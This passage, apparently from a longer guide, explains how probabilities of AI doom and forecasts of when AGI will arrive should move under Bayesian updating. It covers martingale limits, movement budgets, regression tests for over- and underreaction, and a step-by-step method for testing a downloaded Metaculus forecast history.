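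### How worried can a sceptic expect to become?

Under this rule, someone who now holds probability *p* and trusts their later views should think they have at most a *p*/*q* chance of ever reaching a higher probability *q*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this limit to fears about AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023).

To see why, let *r* be the chance that the forecast ever reaches *q*. If the forecaster trusts their later self, they give the event a probability of *q* in the futures where their forecast reaches *q*. Those futures contribute *r* × *q* to today's probability, *p*, and the remaining futures can't contribute less than zero. So *p* is at least *r* × *q*, which means *r* is at most *p*/*q*.

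The same argument applies to the event *not* happening, which has a probability of 1 − *p* today. The chance that the forecast ever falls to a lower probability *q* is therefore at most (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*).

| Probability today | Possible later probability | Highest sound chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 56% |
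| 99.99% | 99% | 1% |

The fourth row puzzled Carlsmith's readers. He had written that nobody should think they have more than a 50% chance of doubling their probability. One reader tried to prove the same for halving it, but found a counterexample instead. A forecaster at 10% could have a 60% chance of falling to 5% and a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. The expected probability is still 10%, even though halving is more likely than not.

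The counterexample is valid. A 10% forecast can fall by at most 10 points but rise by as many as 90, so a small chance of a large rise can balance a large chance of a small fall. At the extreme, about a 95% chance of dropping to 5% balances about a 5% chance of learning that the event is certain. The symmetry is between an event and its opposite, so a pessimist at 99.99% should give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%, just as a sceptic at 0.01% should give at most a 1% chance to ever rising to 1%.

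Together, the two limits restrict how often a sound forecast can go back and forth. Many people who think about AI risk report that their probability of doom swings with their mood. Suppose someone expects to go from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise can have at most a two-thirds chance and each fall at most seven-eighths, so the chance of the whole sequence is less than half a percent. Someone who expects to alternate between two views every week for a year therefore isn't forecasting soundly, even though each swing looks small.

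All of this depends on trusting one's later views. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a fear of flying who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't adopt that higher estimate in advance. On AI, he mostly trusts his future self more than his present self, because he will have seen far more by then.

### People who grew worried after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and many people who had dismissed the danger from AI became much more worried after using it. Carlsmith asked whether they had reacted soundly or failed to think ahead.

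For a single piece of news, the limit is simply that the new probability can't exceed the old one divided by the chance that the news would arrive. Suppose someone in 2022 put doom at 1% and thought it more likely than not that a model as good as GPT-4 would appear soon. The release alone could justify raising that 1% to at most 2%. If they ended up at 10%, either they had privately considered GPT-4 very unlikely, or other evidence moved them, or the 1% was too low to begin with.

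Carlsmith notes that concerned experts were also signing letters and quitting their jobs that spring, which was evidence too. But a sceptic who had been waiting for experts to worry should have asked beforehand how likely they were to do so. If there was a 10% chance, and their worry would have raised the sceptic's probability to above 1%, that probability should already have been above 0.1%.

The limits are strictest for people who give very low probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad put the chance of doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later said even that was too high. Someone who holds that estimate can think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever rise to 1%. If a good new model would be enough to raise it that far, they must have thought such a model almost impossible.

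Many people became worried at the same time, but that doesn't make their reaction less sound. They all saw the same model, GPT-4, and may have been surprised by the same thing, just as forecasters can share an error. Their reaction looks less sound if they also say that GPT-4 was about as good as they had expected.

Carlsmith suspected himself of the same mistake. In a 2021 report he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. By his own rule, he should have given less than a 50% chance to an increase that large. This is weak evidence of an error, since things with a chance a little under 50% happen often. He found stronger evidence in the report itself. It gave a 65% chance that advanced AI systems able to act on their own plans would exist by 2070, which implied only about an 8% chance of doom if such systems were built. He realised that he expected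 to be far more frightened when he faced one than an 8% chance would warrant.

He explains this kind of mistake as a gap between the head and the gut. In his example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, a hypothetical model when he wrote, will be "scary smart". Before its release, they put the chance of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18% overall. When the model does turn out to be scary smart, their gut reacts and they say 50%. If they had anticipated that reaction and trusted it, their forecast would have been 80% × 50% + 20% × 10%, or 42%, from the start.

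In principle, someone could profit from this inconsistency. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in case of doom. Today the person would agree to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, because they expect it to be worth only $20 by then. If GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, they value the ticket at $50 but still have to sell it for $30. Nobody can collect on a bet about doom, but people make similar trades when they choose a career or oppose a law based on a probability they won't hold for long.

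A forecaster who discovers such a mistake shouldn't keep the new number low to look consistent. The limits show that the old and new numbers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to whatever now seems right. He also warns against applying the arithmetic to numbers that people make up on the spot. Someone asked for the chance that the next US president is a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and then, a second later, one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule, that revision had at most a one in ten billion chance of happening, but it shows only that people can't tell such numbers apart.

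### Why sound forecasts often drift

People sometimes conclude from the rule that a sound forecast should always be as likely to go up next as down. If so, a forecast that rises month after month would suggest that the forecaster is too timid to update fully on the evidence. Carlsmith mentions a tweet that advised such people to "just update all the way, bro".

The conclusion is wrong, because the rule fixes only the average of the next move. Gregory Lewis points out that a likely small move in one direction can balance an unlikely large move in the other. When a forecast is lopsided like this, most of its possible paths drift in the same direction, and the forecaster can predict that direction in advance.

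In January 2022, for example, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of winning the French presidential election. Someone who agreed would have expected the next piece of evidence to favour Macron, since he was probably going to win. Lewis supposes that good news for Macron would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. If good news has a two-thirds chance, the average of those two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is still 60%. So the forecaster will probably move up, but has no reason to say more than 60% today.

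Changes in a forecast also look more predictable in hindsight than they were at the time. In the example with the 40% chance of AGI by 2030, the measurement shows a speed-up in 60% of the futures where AGI does arrive by then, so the forecast rises in those futures to 50% on average. In the futures where AGI doesn't arrive by then, it falls to 33% on average. Bayesian Spectacles describes the general result that, if two rival hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability one is expected to gain when it is true equals the probability it is expected to lose when its rival is true. People who already know the answer will therefore tend to find a trend towards it in past forecasts, even those of a perfect forecaster.

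Doom forecasts can drift upwards for the same reason. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives the example of someone who thinks AI will destroy humanity unless a researcher first finds out how to make it safe. Each month without a solution leaves less time to find one, so the probability of doom rises slightly. If someone finds a convincing solution, it falls sharply. The small, likely rises and the large, unlikely fall cancel out on average.

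Even a person who thinks doom is unlikely can reasonably expect to become more worried. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a passenger in a boat drifting down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. The passenger therefore has an 80% chance of passing that point without seeing a sign and becoming more worried, and a 20% chance of learning that there is no waterfall.

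Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely but would probably be harmless should expect to worry more as signs that it is coming accumulate, but only a little more. Without a sign, the passenger's risk rises from 8% to 10%. A passenger who jumps to 50% has either learned something about the size of the waterfall or never believed the 8%.

A steady trend in a forecast can still come from a mistake, but the trend alone doesn't show which one. The forecaster may be reacting too slowly and should move further, or they may be counting the same evidence several times. A reader of *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who moves a little toward a claim each time they hear that another person has come to believe it. If the same hidden evidence convinced all those people, the total movement can easily be too large, and the forecaster should move back. Telling these cases apart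 takes statistical tests on many forecasts.

For the same reason, having the crowd keep moving towards your position isn't much of an achievement. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% on each of ten questions and an overconfident person gives 99%. Nine of the events happen and one doesn't. On those nine questions the crowd moves towards the overconfident person, who looks far-sighted. Yet across all ten, the person's average squared error is 0.098 and that of the crowd's original forecasts is 0.090, so the crowd forecast better.

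### Dates that recede a year every year

Drift matters most for forecasts of when something will happen, because the passage of time alone is evidence. When a year ends without AGI, forecasters can rule out that year as its arrival date.

The simplest case is the forecaster from the discussion of Platt's law, who gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year and so always puts the median equally far ahead. If the rate is *h* per year, the chance that nothing happens for *t* years is e^(−*ht*). The median is the time at which this chance falls to one half, so e^(−*ht*) = 1/2, and

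*t* = ln 2 / *h*, or about 0.693 / *h*.

The formula doesn't contain today's date, so at a rate of 7% a year the median is always 9.9 years away, and the predicted date gets a year later every year until AGI arrives.

| Forecast made at the start of | Median date | Chance of arrival before 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Late 2036 | 50% |
| 2028 | Late 2037 | 47% |
| 2030 | Late 2039 | 39% |
| 2033 | Late 2042 | 24% |
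| 2036 | Late 2045 | 7% |

This forecaster makes no errors. The right-hand column obeys the martingale rule, even though it falls in every row. At the start of 2027, there is a 6.8% chance that AGI arrives during the year, raising the probability to 100%, and a 93.2% chance that it doesn't, lowering the probability to 46.7%. The weighted average is 50.3%, the same as the unrounded figure in the first row. The median date reflects only the case where AGI has not arrived, because nobody publishes a new median once it has. About half of forecasters in this position would see their date move later ten years in a row.

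A forecaster can honestly keep giving the same distance to AGI as time passes, though critics often treat this as proof of bad faith. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said on a podcast that something much like AGI was two to three years away. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that a year and eight months later his estimate was still two to three years, and called this suspicious. But suppose Amodei thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each month, provided it hadn't arrived already, with a median of two and a half years. His forecast then implied a 63% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive in that time and he would give the same estimate again.

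That defence works only for forecasts that assume a constant rate. A forecaster might instead say "three years" because the plan needs three more generations of chips, one a year. Once the first generation has arrived on schedule, the forecast should be two years. If it is still three, something has gone worse than expected, and the forecaster should be able to say what.

A sound forecast can slip by even more than a year per year. Forecasters usually don't know the yearly chance of AGI arriving, and each year without it suggests that the chance is lower than they thought. A report for the funder Open Philanthropy forecast AGI by starting from the founding of the field in 1956 and lowering the yearly chance for each year of failure. The simplest such method is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible yearly chance as equally likely at the start. After 70 years of failure,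 the median arrival date is 71 years ahead, and after 71 years it is 72 years ahead, so the date recedes by two years every year. Few people would forecast AGI this way in 2026, since it ignores everything known about AI except that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

Lopsided curves behave similarly. The invented forecast used to illustrate the difference between a median and a modal year had a 17% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and a median at the end of 2033. If 2028 ends without the milestone, and the forecaster has learned nothing else, only the other 83% of the curve remains. Half of that lies before the spring of 2037, so the median has moved more than three years later over two years. A date that moves later, as the Metaculus date for general AI did between early 2025 and mid-2026, is therefore not in itself a sign of error.

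### Why a median can jump 17 years on little news

A median can also shift by many years when the probabilities behind it have barely changed. A forecaster might think there is a 49% chance that current methods are enough and AGI arrives around 2028, and a 51% chance that they aren't and it arrives around 2045. The cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until around 2045, so the median is about 2045. If news moves two percentage points from the second theory to the first, the median becomes about 2028.

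Now a mildly encouraging result shifts two percentage points from the second theory to the first, making the split 51% to 49%. The median moves 17 years earlier, to about 2028, although the forecaster's view has hardly changed. Reported alone, that shift would look like a dramatic change of mind. The mean moves only about four months, from late summer 2036 to spring 2036.

This example also shows that medians don't follow the martingale rule. Suppose the next result is equally likely to raise the first theory's probability to 51% or lower it to 47%. The average is 49%, the same as its current probability. But the median will move to 2028 in the first case and stay at 2045 in the second, so its expected value is in 2036. The forecaster therefore expects the median to move eight and a half years earlier, but still has no reason to change it today. As a reader of *Are Metaculus AI Timelines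 Inconsistent?* explained, this is because the median isn't a linear function.

How far a real median moves depends on how steep the forecast's cumulative probability curve is where it crosses 50%. For small changes, the shift in years is roughly the number of percentage points moved across the median, divided by the points per year the forecast assigns to nearby dates. In his essay *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for transformative AI by US presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The median falls in the next term, where the curve rises by nearly nine points a year, so moving two points across it would shift it by about three months. Someone torn between two theories has a much flatter curve around the median, and the same two points could shift it by years.

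Reporting the mean wouldn't solve the problem in practice. The mean follows the martingale rule when it exists, but a few very late dates can dominate it. According to readers of Ord's essay, the middle 80% of Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence runs from 2027 to 2195. Moving one percentage point of probability from 2035 to 2195 would push the mean back by 1.6 years without changing the forecast for the next decade.

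The safest figure to track is the probability that transformative AI arrives by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030. The rule applies to it, and it changes by as much as the forecaster's belief about that date does. When two forecasters' medians move by different amounts after the same news, this probability can show whether the news changed one forecaster's beliefs more, or whether that forecaster's probability was spread more thinly across the years around the median.

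## How can one measure whether a forecast moves too much or too little?

A forecast's history can show that it moves too much or too little before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. One method compares how far a probability has moved with how much the forecaster's uncertainty has fallen. Another checks whether each revision helps to predict the next. Both methods need far more data than a single AGI question provides, and in both, a change in who is forecasting can look like forecasters changing their minds.

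### Turning dates into probabilities

Median dates don't follow the martingale rule, so an analyst has to work with probabilities instead. The analyst chooses a few fixed dates, such as the ends of 2028, 2030 and 2035, and reads from every saved forecast the probability that the milestone arrives by each date. This gives a separate series of probabilities for each date.

Many forecast histories contain only the median and the quartiles, which are the dates by which the forecast gives a 25% and a 75% chance. An analyst can estimate the probabilities for dates in between by drawing straight lines between these points. In early 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' harder question gave a 50% chance by April 2030 and a 75% chance by April 2038, so a straight line gives 58% by October 2032. By July 2026, the median had moved two and a half years later, to October 2032, which means the probability for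 that date had fallen by only about eight points, to 50%.

Surveys need more care because a question about AGI "within ten years" refers to 2033 if people answer it in 2023 and to 2036 if they answer it in 2026. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, call this a rolling event, as opposed to a fixed event such as arrival by the end of 2030. A revision is the change between two forecasts of the same event, so it can only be measured for fixed events.

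An analyst can quickly describe the size of a forecast's move by dividing the shift in its median by the width of the middle half of its distribution, from the 25% date to the 75% date. A one-year shift is small against a 17-year width (a ratio of 0.06) but large against a two-year width (0.5).

Some movement comes from the passage of time alone, so this ratio cannot show by itself whether a forecast moves too much or too little. If a forecaster gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year, and the middle half of the forecast spans 17 years, the forecast scores 0.06 for each year that AGI does not arrive, even if the forecaster learns nothing else.

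Dates also lack a natural scale. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, imagine an expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. A sound forecaster would almost never produce such a path if the true value must be 0 or 1. But if it could be as high as ten billion or as low as minus ten billion, a tiny chance of an extreme result could justify every bounce.

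If the range of possible dates is limited, the expected sum of squared shifts in the mean date can't exceed the mean's distance from the latest possible date multiplied by its distance from the earliest. In spring 2026, Manifold's mean was 2036 and its range ended in 2100, so the limit was about 64 × 10, or 640. That would allow 640 one-year shifts, which is too loose to show that any forecaster moves too much. Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, which makes a much tighter limit possible.

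### A budget for movement

Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50% and falls to zero when the forecaster is certain either way. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, over any period, a sound forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

For the forecaster who gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a new measurement had a 36% chance of raising the forecast to 67% and a 64% chance of lowering it to 25%. The expected movement is 36% × 0.267² + 64% × 0.15², or 0.04. Uncertainty starts at 0.24 and ends at either 0.222 or 0.188, so expected uncertainty after the measurement is 0.20, which is also a change of 0.04.

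To prove it in general, let *p* be today's probability and *q* tomorrow's. Multiplying out the brackets shows that movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

The forecaster already knows *p*, and by the martingale rule *q* equals *p* on average, so the right side averages zero. The same holds for every later step, and adding the steps gives the result for any period. The proof holds whether news comes steadily or in bursts.

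Uncertainty is zero once the outcome is known, so the expected movement over the life of a question is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 30%, that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A five-point move adds 0.05², or 0.0025, so 84 such moves add up to 0.21. A ten-point move adds four times as much, so 21 are enough.

| Starting probability | Movement budget | One-point moves | Five-point moves | Ten-point moves |
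|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2,500 | 100 | 25 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 2,100 | 84 | 21 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 1,600 | 64 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 900 | 36 | 9 |

The budget includes the final jump to 0% or 100%. Suppose a forecaster stays at 30% until the answer is known. The final jump uses 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does, for an average, weighted 70:30, of 0.21. So a forecaster who ignores all the news passes this test.

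### How often should a forecast move?

Thomas Kwa uses the same arithmetic in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* to argue that a probability of doom should often move by one percentage point. He calculated 2,500 such steps for a forecast starting at 50%, as in the top row of the table. One reader used the argument to check his own probability of doom, which often moved by five points within one to three weeks. He concluded that he was updating too much, because the arithmetic allows only about 100 moves of that size over ten years, or fewer than one a month.

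Another reader objected that beliefs need not follow Brownian motion, the random jitter that Kwa used as his model. News about AI could instead come as occasional shocks after months of nothing. The objection is right about how often beliefs move, but the budget holds for any pattern of news.

Kwa answered that one-point moves should still be common if big shocks account for less than half of the movement. If the starting probability is 50% and ten-point shocks use half the budget, there would be about 12 such shocks in ten years. The other half would allow 1,250 one-point moves, or more than two a week. He compared this with the stock market, where weekly moves of 1% are common and moves of 10% happen only a couple of times a decade.

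An average can also mislead. A forecast that starts at 1% and moves one point at a time takes 99 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%, but half the time it reaches 0% on the first step. The average is high because a few paths are very long. Kwa advised people not to aim for a one-point change every week, since thinking about the question matters more than counting updates.

### Why one question isn't enough

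A sound forecaster will often exceed the budget by chance. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone predicting whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. The forecast starts at 25% and has a budget of 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. So half of the time, this forecaster exceeds the budget by two-thirds without making any mistake.

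An analyst needs to see much more movement than that to be suspicious of the forecasts on a single question. Movement can't be negative, so if it averages 0.21, it can exceed 4.2 at most 5% of the time, because 5% of 4.2 is already 0.21. Augenblick and Rabin also bound how much movement can vary, which lowers the threshold for a 30% forecast to about 2.5, or nearly 250 ten-point moves. Their threshold for a 50% forecast is 2.69, although their numerical searches suggest that the true one is nearer 1.31.

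There is no such threshold for too little movement. The forecaster from the earlier example starts at 50% and thinks doom could come without warning at any time in the next ten years. If it doesn't come, the 120 monthly steps down to zero add up to a movement of only about 0.002, less than a hundredth of the budget.

The remedy is to combine many questions. For each step, the analyst subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement, then averages the differences and divides the average by its standard error. If the result is more than about two, chance is an unlikely explanation. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this test only when total movement across all the questions is at least 3. Questions that start at 30% have an expected movement of 0.21 each, so reaching 3 takes about 15 such questions, followed to resolution.

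Splitting one AGI forecast into 15 dates doesn't produce 15 independent questions. The chances of arrival by 2030, 2031 and 2032 rise and fall together, and one mistaken belief will distort them all.

The movement test can miss a bias even when it covers many questions. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who saw a series of clues, each pointing to the right answer 75% of the time, and who gave every clue 20% too much weight. The test detected this overreaction in only 23% of simulations with 30 questions and 62% with 100 questions.

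The movement test also can't distinguish overreacting to new evidence from forgetting old evidence. In another of their simulations, someone who gave new evidence 15% too much weight exceeded the movement budget by 16%. Someone who weighed new evidence correctly but let 5% of the weight of past evidence fade at each step exceeded it by 14%.

The test is weakest for forecasts near 50%. The factor (2*p* − 1) in the proof is zero at 50%, so the test can't detect the error even when a forecaster always moves from 50% to 75%. For an AGI question, a fixed date with a probability around 20% or 80% is therefore more informative than one with a probability near 50%.

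A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still fail the movement test. If they read each piece of evidence correctly but remember only the latest one, their forecasts can be calibrated, but will swing back and forth without ever becoming more certain.

### Histories that stop before AGI arrives

AGI hasn't arrived, so the available forecast data lack the sudden jumps to 100% that would balance the slow declines. The forecaster with a constant 7% rate of arrival lowers the chance of AGI before 2037 again and again, and these repeated declines can be mistaken for underreaction.

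An analyst can correct for this by working out what the old forecast implies once some time has passed without AGI. Let *A* be the old chance of arrival by today, and *B* the old chance of arrival by the fixed date. If nothing has happened and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the new probability should be

(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

The invented forecast made at the end of 2026 gave a 5% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and a 35% chance by the end of 2030. If 2027 ends without the milestone, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 should fall to 30/95, or 31.6%. If the forecaster instead says 36%, the raw figure has risen by one point, but the revision due to news is 4.4 points.

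The movement test and the regressions below both use these adjusted revisions. For the movement test, the step goes from 31.6% to 36%.

### Do revisions predict later revisions?

Economists have tested forecasts of inflation and growth for decades by checking whether past revisions predict new ones. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast weakly efficient if it already makes full use of the information in past forecasts. In that case, a revision should tell us nothing about the next one. The test is a regression, a line fitted through many pairs of successive revisions:

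this revision = *a* + *b* × previous revision + surprise.

A sound forecaster has a *b* of zero. If *b* is positive, revisions tend to be followed by more in the same direction, which indicates underreaction. Suppose *b* is 0.4 and the forecast has just risen by five points. We should expect it to rise another two points next month, 0.8 the month after and so on, for a total of 8.3 points including the first five. The forecaster should have moved the full 8.3 points at once. If *b* is −0.4, we should expect the forecaster to reverse part of the rise, and a move of about 3.6 points would have been enough.

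Sound forecasts look spiky on a graph. Bakhshi and colleagues contrast them with forecasts that move smoothly towards the outcome, which look more sensible, but anyone could have predicted their next move.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, instead compare revisions with the errors that remain afterwards. The error is the outcome minus the forecast, so it is positive when the forecast was too low:

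error = *a* + *b* × latest revision + surprise.

If *b* is positive, forecasts that have just gone up are still too low on average, so the forecasters underreacted; if it is negative, those forecasts are too high on average, so the forecasters overreacted. In the models that Coibion and Gorodnichenko use, a *b* of 1 means the average forecast moves only half as far as it should when news arrives.

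This can be applied to AGI even though there is no outcome yet, because a later forecast can stand in for the outcome. Once the event is settled, the final forecast equals the outcome, so today's error is the sum of all future revisions. Bakhshi and colleagues use this to show that if errors are unpredictable, revisions must be too.

Suppose a forecast for 2030 rises from 30% to 35% in March and stands at 41% a year later, after adjusting for the passage of time. Using the later forecast in place of the outcome, we estimate March's error as +6 points, in the same direction as March's revision. If this keeps happening, the forecaster is underreacting. The substitution works because a sound forecaster's later probability equals the earlier one on average. However, we need the actual outcome to detect a mistake that the forecaster still hasn't corrected a year later.

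| Test | Sign of underreaction | Sign of overreaction |
|---|---|---|
| Movement minus the fall in uncertainty | Negative | Positive |
| Revision on previous revision | Positive *b* | Negative *b* |
| Error on latest revision | Positive *b* | Negative *b* |

The revisions in these regressions must not overlap. If an analyst calculates a three-month change every month, neighbouring changes share two months, so even a perfect forecaster's neighbouring revisions will have a correlation of about 0.67. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, avoided this overlap by measuring revisions over three months and comparing each with the revision three months earlier. The stand-in errors also overlap when they cover a year and the analyst calculates them monthly, so the regression's standard errors need a correction.

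Ordinary correlation tests also give false positives on probabilities, because moves are large near 50% and tiny near certainty. When Augenblick and Rabin ran a simple correlation test on 100 simulated questions with a sound forecaster, the test wrongly found a fault 67% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Standard errors that allow for changing variability largely fix this.

### How many revisions are enough?

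With *n* independent revisions, a correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if its absolute value exceeds roughly 1.96/√*n*. For 40 revisions, which take more than three years to collect from a monthly series, the threshold is about 0.31.

In a series of 40 revisions, a measured correlation of 0.2 between successive revisions is compatible with both sound forecasting and considerable underreaction. Even a true correlation of 0.31 would be detected only about half the time. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.1 from zero takes about 384 revisions, or 32 years of monthly data.

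Recording the forecast every day adds little information about slow reactions. If people take three months to absorb a new result, the correlation between one day's change and the next will hardly show it. The spacing between observations has to match the delay, which the analyst usually doesn't know. The movement test avoids this problem because it doesn't require a guess about how long a reversal takes. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulated overreaction, with 100 questions, the movement test detected the mistake 62% of the time, compared with 14% for a test of successive revisions.

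Pooling forecasts of several events is the better way to gain statistical power. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed this for cases where each event has only a short history of forecasts. For AI, one could combine AGI questions with questions about benchmark scores, product releases and company revenue, many of which resolve within a year. The result would describe how a platform or a person responds to AI news in general, and we would have to assume that they revise their AGI forecasts the same way.

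Pooling also protects against a single late shock. Bakhshi and colleagues point out that a surprise just before the outcome can make every earlier forecast of that event wrong in the same direction, even if the forecasters made no mistakes. The arrival of AGI will be one event, so one surprise could make the entire record of forecasts about it wrong in this way.

### When a crowd looks slower or jumpier than its members

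The test results depend on which series of forecasts the analyst uses. For a crowd forecast, that series depends partly on who updates, who joins and how the question is worded.

An average forecast can seem to underreact to news when some of the forecasts in it are out of date. Suppose 100 people all give AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and news arrives that justifies 50%. Each month, half of the people who haven't yet read the news read it and move straight to 50%. The average goes to 40%, then 45%, then 47.5%. Each revision is half the previous one, so *b* in Nordhaus' regression is 0.5, even though everyone who moved reacted correctly. The average's total movement, measured by squared changes, is also only a third of what it would have been if everyone had moved at once.

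A crowd's average forecast can appear slow to move even when every member updates constantly. Coibion and Gorodnichenko describe forecasters who each see a slightly different, noisy version of the truth. Each is right to discount their own version, since it might be noise. Averaging cancels the noise but not the discounting, so the average moves too little. This effect can be strong enough to outweigh overreaction by individuals. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual economic forecasters typically overreacted while their consensus underreacted.

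Forecasters may also hold back deliberately. A well-known forecaster who wants to seem consistent might revise a forecast by less than the news warrants. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that this produces the same positive *b* as missing information does, so the regression alone can't distinguish concern for reputation from failure to notice the news.

New forecasters can make a crowd's probability jump and then reverse, which looks like overreaction, even if nobody changes their mind. On Metaculus' general AI question, the newest 60 or so forecasts have half of the total weight. Suppose everyone is at 30% when an exciting model comes out, and 60 enthusiasts join at 50%. The crowd's probability jumps to 40%. Over the next few months, the regulars renew their forecasts at 30%, regain most of the weight, and bring the crowd's probability back down.

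To avoid such effects, Dovern and colleagues followed individual forecasters. They matched different spellings of the same institution's name, decided which forecaster had continued after each merger, and dropped anyone with fewer than ten forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin left out one year of a geopolitical forecasting project because the organisers had opened it to the general public, who took part more sporadically. That year's data had more excess movement. Changing membership could explain this, but the newcomers may also have been worse forecasters.

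Editing the question can make forecasters appear to underreact or overreact. The survey that Bakhshi and colleagues studied switched from one measure of UK inflation to another in mid-1998, so earlier and later answers referred to different things. If a platform tightens its definition of AGI and the forecast falls from 40% to 30%, the fall uses 0.01 of the movement budget without any news about AI. If people notice the edit gradually, the slow fall looks like underreaction. If the platform later relaxes the definition, the reversal looks like overreaction.

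Errors in copying the data add movement. An independent error with a typical size of one percentage point adds about 0.0002 per reading. That adds up to 0.02 over 100 readings, a tenth of the movement budget for a 30% forecast, and to 0.2 over 1,000 daily readings, nearly the whole budget. The errors also make successive revisions look negatively correlated, because a reading that is too high creates a false rise and then a false fall. Rounding has a small and erratic effect unless it is coarse. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 5% changed the measured movement by about 0.1%, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised it by 9%.

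### Testing a downloaded history

An analyst who has downloaded the history of an AGI forecast can proceed in this order:

1. **Check what the series measures.** Collect every version of the question and every change in how the platform combines forecasts. Split the history wherever either changed, and don't count the change across the split as a revision.
2. **Choose the fixed dates and the spacing before looking for patterns.** Two or three dates are enough, preferably with starting probabilities near 20% or 80%. Monthly spacing is a reasonable default for a crowd. Trying many combinations and reporting the most striking one will produce false discoveries.
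3. **Convert each forecast into probabilities for those dates.** Use the full curve if it is available, and otherwise interpolate between the quartiles. Leave out dates far beyond the quartiles, where interpolation becomes guesswork.
4. **Allow for the passage of time.** Use the formula (*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*) to find what the previous forecast implies now that AGI hasn't arrived, and measure each revision from there.
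5. **Add up the movement and the fall in uncertainty.** Report the difference between them. A ratio is easier to read, but it makes no sense if uncertainty has risen, as it does when a forecast goes from 30% to 40%.
6. **Decide whether there is enough data for a verdict.** If total movement is below 3, treat the difference as a description. Twelve five-point moves that take a forecast from 30% to 40% have a movement of only 0.03, and the difference is little more than one standard error from zero.
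7. **Run the two regressions.** Use revisions that don't overlap and standard errors that allow for changing variability. Let the forecast six or 12 months later stand in for the outcome. Report the range of values of *b* that the data allow, because a result of "not significant" from 40 revisions can hide a large bias.
8. **Repeat the tests on individuals.** If the platform releases individual histories, follow the people who forecast throughout. If the crowd underreacts but they don't, stale forecasts or averaging are the likely cause. If the crowd's jumps disappear, newcomers probably caused them.
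9. **Remove the largest revision and run everything again.** In a short series, one model release or one edited question can determine the sign of the result.
10. **Pool with other questions.** Add resolved questions on which the same people forecast, and treat questions that respond to the same news as one group when calculating standard errors.

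## Do people usually overreact or underreact to news?

People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A group's average forecast can move too little after news even when most of its members overreact. These results come from geopolitics, economics, sport and finance, where researchers have thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, but nobody has such data for AGI.

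### Forecasters who move too much

Augenblick and Rabin applied their movement test to a forecasting project that ran from 2011 to 2014. Their data included 593,218 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events by 3,408 volunteers. The organisers encouraged the volunteers to update their forecasts and paid them for taking part, but not for accuracy. On average, the volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, and 64% of the volunteers updated too much.

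Careless reporting is unlikely to explain this excess movement. Someone who believed the probability was 50% would typically have to misstate that belief by about 13 points to produce so much of it. Excess movement also seems to be a habit of particular people. Among those who forecast more than average, the correlation between their excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71.

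Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closer to the standard. Across 286,257 sporting events, they moved only 4.6% too much after Augenblick and Rabin removed the rapid changes that looked like trading noise. The risk of losing money may make bettors more careful, but sport also differs from geopolitics in many other ways.

A computer program can also fail the test. After each play, the website FanGraphs estimates a baseball team's chance of winning from what happened in similar past situations. Across 11,753 games, its estimates moved 7% too little.

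### Weak and strong evidence

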